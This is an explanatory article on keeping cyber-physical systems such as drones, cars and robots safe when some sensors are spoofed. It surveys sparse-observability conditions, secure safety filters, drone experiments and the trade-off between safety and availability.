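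*Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks* (Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi, 2012) proves that if an attacker can falsify up to q sensors, software can recover the true state only if removing any 2q sensors would still leave enough to determine it. Without measurement noise, this condition is also sufficient.

The number is 2q instead of q because the attacker can make genuine readings look false. Suppose two states, A and B, would produce different readings on only 2q sensors. If A is the true state, the attacker can make q of those sensors report the readings for B while the other q report the readings for A. The software would receive the same data if B were true and the attacker had falsified the other q sensors. If A and B differ on more than 2q sensors, more than q genuine readings contradict B, so an attack on q sensors cannot explain them all.

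To state the condition exactly, let the state change from x to Ax in each time step, and let the sensors report Cx plus whatever the attacker adds. Over T time steps, software can correct q false sensors if and only if

|supp(Cz) ∪ supp(CAz) ∪ … ∪ supp(CAᵀ⁻¹z)| > 2q

for every z other than zero. Here z is the difference between two possible starting states, "supp" lists the sensors whose readings that difference would change, and the exponent T − 1 counts time steps. For a single time step, this is the same condition that lets an error-correcting code restore a damaged message.

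Shoukry and Tabuada, in *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks* (2013), expressed the condition for correcting false sensors through a property called sparse observability. A system is k-sparse observable if its state "remains observable after eliminating any choice of k sensors" (*Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise*, 2015). Correcting q false sensors requires 2q-sparse observability, which is impossible if half or more of the sensors are false. The survey *Sparsity in control problems* (2026) still gives this as the fundamental limit.

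### When a majority of genuine sensors is not enough

Fawzi and colleagues also proved that, for almost all combinations of motion and sensors, software can correct for false sensors if they make up fewer than half the total, or up to three of eight. "Almost all" here means nearly every possible choice of the numbers in A and C, but real machines are often exceptions because each sensor measures one particular quantity.

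*Safety of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (Tan, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes such an exception. Its example vehicle moves on a flat surface and has eight sensors, with two for position and two for speed in each of two directions. Without the two sensors for east–west position, software could use the vehicle's speed to calculate how far it had travelled, but not where it had started. The vehicle therefore fails the condition even if only one of its eight sensors is false.

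The vehicle can still determine its speed, because successive positions also show how fast it is moving. If its software ignores both speed sensors for one direction, it can use the position sensors instead, and vice versa. Tan and colleagues show that such a vehicle can obey a speed limit when any one of its sensors gives false readings, even if it cannot tell exactly where it is.

*Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) proves that, in general, the sensors need to determine only the quantities in the checker's rule. In a model of a six-cell mobile phone network, the checker could tolerate one false data source when the rule covered every cell, two when it covered a single cell, and three when it covered only the total load. Some other narrow rules brought no improvement.

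### Choosing an action that is safe in every possible state

When there are too few sensors to identify the true state, software can use a method from Tan and colleagues' 2024 paper to find every state that the readings allow. If at most q of p sensors are false, at least p − q are genuine. The software assumes that each group of p − q sensors is genuine and keeps as plausible any state consistent with the group's recent readings and the commands the machine has carried out. The resulting set always includes the true state, because at least one group contains only genuine sensors.

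The size of the set depends on how many spare sensors the machine has. If the machine is 2q-sparse observable, the set contains only the true state. If the machine is only q-sparse observable, the set is finite. With less redundancy, the set can be infinite.

The table applies this method to distance sensors on a car that needs 20 metres to brake.

| Distance readings | False sensors assumed possible | Plausible distances | Action safe in every case |
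|---|---|---|---|
| 15, 15 and 80 m | 1 | 15 m | Brake |
| 15, 80 and 80 m | 1 | 80 m | Drive on |
| 15 and 80 m | 1 | 15 or 80 m | Brake |
| 15, 80 and 80 m | 2 | 15 or 80 m | Brake |
| 80, 80 and 80 m | 2 | 80 m | Drive on |

In the third row, the car can respond safely without identifying which sensor is false, because braking avoids the obstacle at either distance. A plan checker such as RoboGuard could in principle do something similar by treating a region as occupied if any plausible list of objects includes a person there.

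### The safety filter and its inequality

For a moving machine, Tan and colleagues use a safety filter to choose the action. Let h(x) be the safety margin in state x, such as a drone's distance from a boundary it must not cross. The margin is positive inside the permitted area and zero at its edge. If the command u takes the machine from state x to Ax + Bu in the next time step, the filter requires

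h(Ax + Bu) ≥ (1 − γ)·h(x),

where γ is a number between 0 and 1. The machine may use up at most the fraction γ of its remaining margin in each step, so the margin never becomes negative. With γ at 0.05, a drone 2 metres from the boundary may move at most 10 centimetres closer in the next step. From the commands that meet this requirement, the filter picks the one closest to what the planner wanted.

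An ordinary safety filter applies the inequality to one estimated state. The secure version looks for a single command that satisfies the inequality for every plausible state. In one simulation, an attacker falsified three of the eight sensors so that the readings followed a false path consistent with the vehicle's dynamics. The software found four plausible states and could not tell which was true, but the filter kept both the vehicle's real path and the false one inside the permitted square.

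Finding every plausible state can take a lot of computing. With eight sensors and up to three false ones, there are 56 groups of sensors to check. With 20 sensors and up to six false ones, there are 38,760. In *Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (2025), Tan, Ong and colleagues avoid much of this work by calculating a cautious limit on the command directly, which is faster but may restrict the machine more than necessary. They also explain that software cannot simply accept the state that most sensors support, because if only a few sensors measure some part of the state, most of those may be false.

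*Secure Safety Filter Design for Sampled-data Nonlinear Systems under Sensor Spoofing Attacks* (Tan, Ong and colleagues, 2025) extends the method further, to machines whose motion does not follow linear equations. It simulates a wheeled robot with five sensors, two of which gave false readings. A remote controller received only those two readings, which showed the robot on its planned path while it was crossing the boundary. With the secure filter, which received all five readings, the robot stayed inside the boundary.

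### The drone test

*Secure Safety Filter* (Tan, Sundar and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of the method on a real four-rotor drone. The drone flew between four points inside a square boundary 6 metres wide. Its computer received two sets of position and speed readings. In each test, the drone first flew with an ordinary safety filter. The researchers then falsified one position reading, and finally switched on the secure filter.

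The drone received four kinds of false reading: a fixed value of 2.5 metres, a value with random noise, a quarter of the true value, and the true value plus 1.5 metres. With the ordinary filter, the drone crossed the boundary in every case except the noise. With the secure filter, it returned to the permitted area and continued its route.

With 1.5 metres added, the real drone had to stay at least 1.5 metres from the right-hand edge to keep both plausible positions inside the boundary. This put a quarter of the 6-metre square out of reach. If an attacker added 7 metres, the two positions could never both be inside the square.

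The software also had to allow for ordinary measurement noise, so it assumed an upper limit on the noise and treated each plausible state as a small region instead of a point. The filter then ensured safety for every state in those regions.

The test was easier than a real attack in two ways. First, the second set of readings was a copy of the first, so the two agreed perfectly until the researchers changed one. Two independent units would normally differ a little. Second, the researchers made the change in software, after the flight controller had estimated the drone's position and speed, so the controller kept its true readings. A real GPS spoofer could have misled the controller and both GPS receivers. The results support the filter's method but do not show that the drone could withstand spoofing by radio or sound. Tan and colleagues plan to test independent units and physical attacks.

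### One ghost can stop the machine

A checker that acts on the worst plausible state is hard to fool by hiding an obstacle. If an attacker hides a pedestrian from the LiDAR but not from the radar, it is still plausible that a pedestrian is there, so the car brakes. The same rule makes the car brake for a fake obstacle that only the LiDAR reports, so an attacker can use it to stop the car.

Al-Eryani proves that a checker with too few sensors to meet the 2q condition for its rule cannot avoid a trade between safety and availability, the machine's ability to keep working. When a safe state and an unsafe one produce identical readings, the checker has to intervene in both, which sacrifices availability, or in neither, which sacrifices safety. A better detector or a faster computer does not help, because the readings are the same in both states.

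In Al-Eryani's simulated phone network, a checker that accepted the state the attacker wanted never intervened, and the load deviation reached about 53 times the safe limit. A checker that considered every plausible state kept the deviation to 58% of the limit, but only by switching to the backup controller. An attacker could force this switch at will by pushing the network far enough towards its limit.

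Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl (2025), in *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks*, simulated both kinds of error in cars by altering the list of detected objects instead of spoofing a sensor. On a motorway, when the vehicle ahead disappeared from the list for more than 0.4 seconds, the car crashed in 27.3% of runs. When they added a false obstacle, the car made an emergency stop in 41.8% of runs. It did not crash in those runs, but in 38.7% of them the time gap between vehicles fell below 1.2 seconds just after the braking, which increased the risk of a rear-end collision.

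The researchers then changed the braking rules. Slowing down whenever detections became unstable cut the crash rate from 27.3% to 9.4% but made journeys 6.8% longer. Requiring an obstacle to appear in three consecutive scans cut false emergency stops by 63.7%. Most of the false obstacles that caused braking lasted less than 0.3 seconds, so this second change is less useful against a spoofer who can keep a false obstacle in view. It also delays braking for a real obstacle that has just come into view.

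The percentages should be read with some caution. In normal runs, the car made emergency stops 6.1% of the time, although the time to collision never fell below 1.6 seconds and braking was supposed to start only at 1.2 seconds. Ganiuly and colleagues do not explain the mismatch.

*Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026) describes similar outcomes on a real military vehicle with cameras and a LiDAR. The attacker used malware inside the LiDAR rather than spoofing, and activated it from about 30 metres away. When the malware made the LiDAR report an error, the vehicle made an emergency stop. False obstacles caused the vehicle to abandon its mission, and hiding a real obstacle led to a collision.

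### Where stopping is safe

For a warehouse robot, stopping is usually a good response to conflicting sensor readings. A robot moving at 1.5 m/s and braking at 1 m/s² stops in about 1.1 metres. The main drawback is lost work, although a stopped robot can also block an aisle or an emergency exit. If false obstacles often stop the robots, staff may start to override the checker, much as some pilots got used to ignoring false terrain warnings.

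On a motorway, stopping can cause a crash. Suppose two cars are travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h), 1.2 seconds apart, and the front car brakes at 7 m/s² for an obstacle that isn't there. If the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes equally hard, their car still hits the front car at a relative speed of about 38 km/h. Yahia and colleagues point out in their study of mirror attacks that even an early stop is hazardous, because human drivers cannot see any reason for it.

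Slowing down early is often a better compromise. If one sensor reports an obstacle 200 metres ahead and another reports a clear road, a car travelling at 30 m/s can begin braking at 2.25 m/s², which is hard enough to stop in time if the obstacle is real and gentle enough to give following traffic more time to react. As the car gets closer, other sensors may confirm or rule out the obstacle. An attacker can prevent this by making a false obstacle appear only when the car is already close to it.

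A drone cannot simply stop, because its rotors have to keep it in the air. To hover, it needs a good estimate of its own motion, which the spoofed helicopter at White Sands lacked. It can land only if there is a safe place below. In the drone test, the fallback was to command zero speed when the filter found no safe command. This was reasonable because the flight controller still had correct readings, but a drone with a false speed estimate could drift while appearing to hover.

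### Counting attacks instead of sensors

The 2q condition counts sensors as if the attacker had to falsify each one separately. In practice, one attack may affect every sensor of the same kind, as it did with the yacht's GPS antennas. Suppose two LiDARs and a radar measure the distance to an obstacle 15 metres ahead, and a single laser makes both LiDARs report 80 metres. If the software assumes at most one sensor is false, it rejects the radar's reading, which is the only correct one, and the car keeps driving toward the obstacle.

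Designers should count sensors as one if a single attack can falsify them all. To correct for one such attack, they need at least three groups of sensors that can each determine the relevant quantity, and no single attack should be able to falsify more than one group. A camera, a radar and a LiDAR come closer to this than three LiDARs.

The checker may need fewer sensors if the attacker can't reach some of them. Al-Eryani shows that if these trusted sensors alone determine the state, the checker can tolerate all the others being false at once. In one version of the phone network, adding a third trusted data source raised the number of false sources the checker could tolerate from two to six. Trusted sensors give the checker an independent way to learn the true state, which the original argument assumed it lacked.

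It is hard to be sure that an attacker cannot spoof a given sensor. Wheel sensors can reveal a spoofed map match, but Tan and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers triggered a vehicle's anti-lock brakes by spoofing its speed sensors.

### An unknown number of false sensors

Designers have to choose q without knowing how many sensors an attacker will falsify. If q is too low, the guarantee can fail suddenly instead of weakening gradually. In the table's second row, the software assumes one false sensor and calculates that the obstacle is 80 metres away. If both of the 80-metre readings are false, the car drives into an obstacle that the third sensor measured correctly. Assuming two false sensors avoids this, but the car then brakes whenever any of the three sensors reports something close.

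The theory also assumes that the attacker controls the same sensors throughout the period the software analyses. Fawzi and colleagues justify this by saying that it takes time to gain control of a sensor. That is reasonable for hacking but less so for spoofing, because someone with a laser can aim it at a different sensor within seconds. If the attack reaches a LiDAR and then a camera during the same period, both count towards q.

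Obstacles are harder to check than the machine's own position because their motion is less predictable. Equations can describe how a drone responds to its motors, but a pedestrian may stop or turn at any moment. A false track that would be impossible for the drone may be plausible for a pedestrian. Comparing different sensors' readings from the same moment still helps, but earlier readings rule out fewer false states.

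### When no action is safe in every plausible state

Two plausible states can require opposite actions. For example, a stopped car may be just ahead with a clear road behind, or the road ahead may be clear with a lorry close behind. Braking hard is safe only in the first state, and driving on only in the second. Changing lanes might avoid both dangers, but the adjacent lane may be occupied in one of the plausible states.

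Tan and colleagues prove that the nonlinear filter can always find a safe command if the sensors identify a single state and the machine has a safe command in every state. If several states are plausible, the guarantee holds only while some command is safe in all of them, which they say is hard to verify in advance. When no such command exists, the proof no longer applies, and the designer has to choose which risk to accept, for example by acting on the most probable state or by avoiding the most serious harm.

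### Moving to expose a false sensor

A machine may be able to rule out some plausible states by moving. *Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) proposes software that continually estimates how likely each sensor is to be under attack. When the software is uncertain, it chooses a movement that should produce clearly different readings from attacked and unattacked sensors, then disables the sensors it judges to be under attack.

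Software can check the simulated wheeled robot's heading sensor while the robot is driving, because its changing position reveals which way it is facing. The software can't do this when the robot stands still, so stopping can reduce the risk of a collision but make it harder to tell which sensor is false.

The method works only if the motion is nonlinear, as it is when a robot turns. With linear motion, a known command changes the predictions for all plausible states in the same way, so the command cannot help tell them apart. Even a well-chosen movement may fail against an attacker who tracks the machine closely and adjusts the false readings to match.
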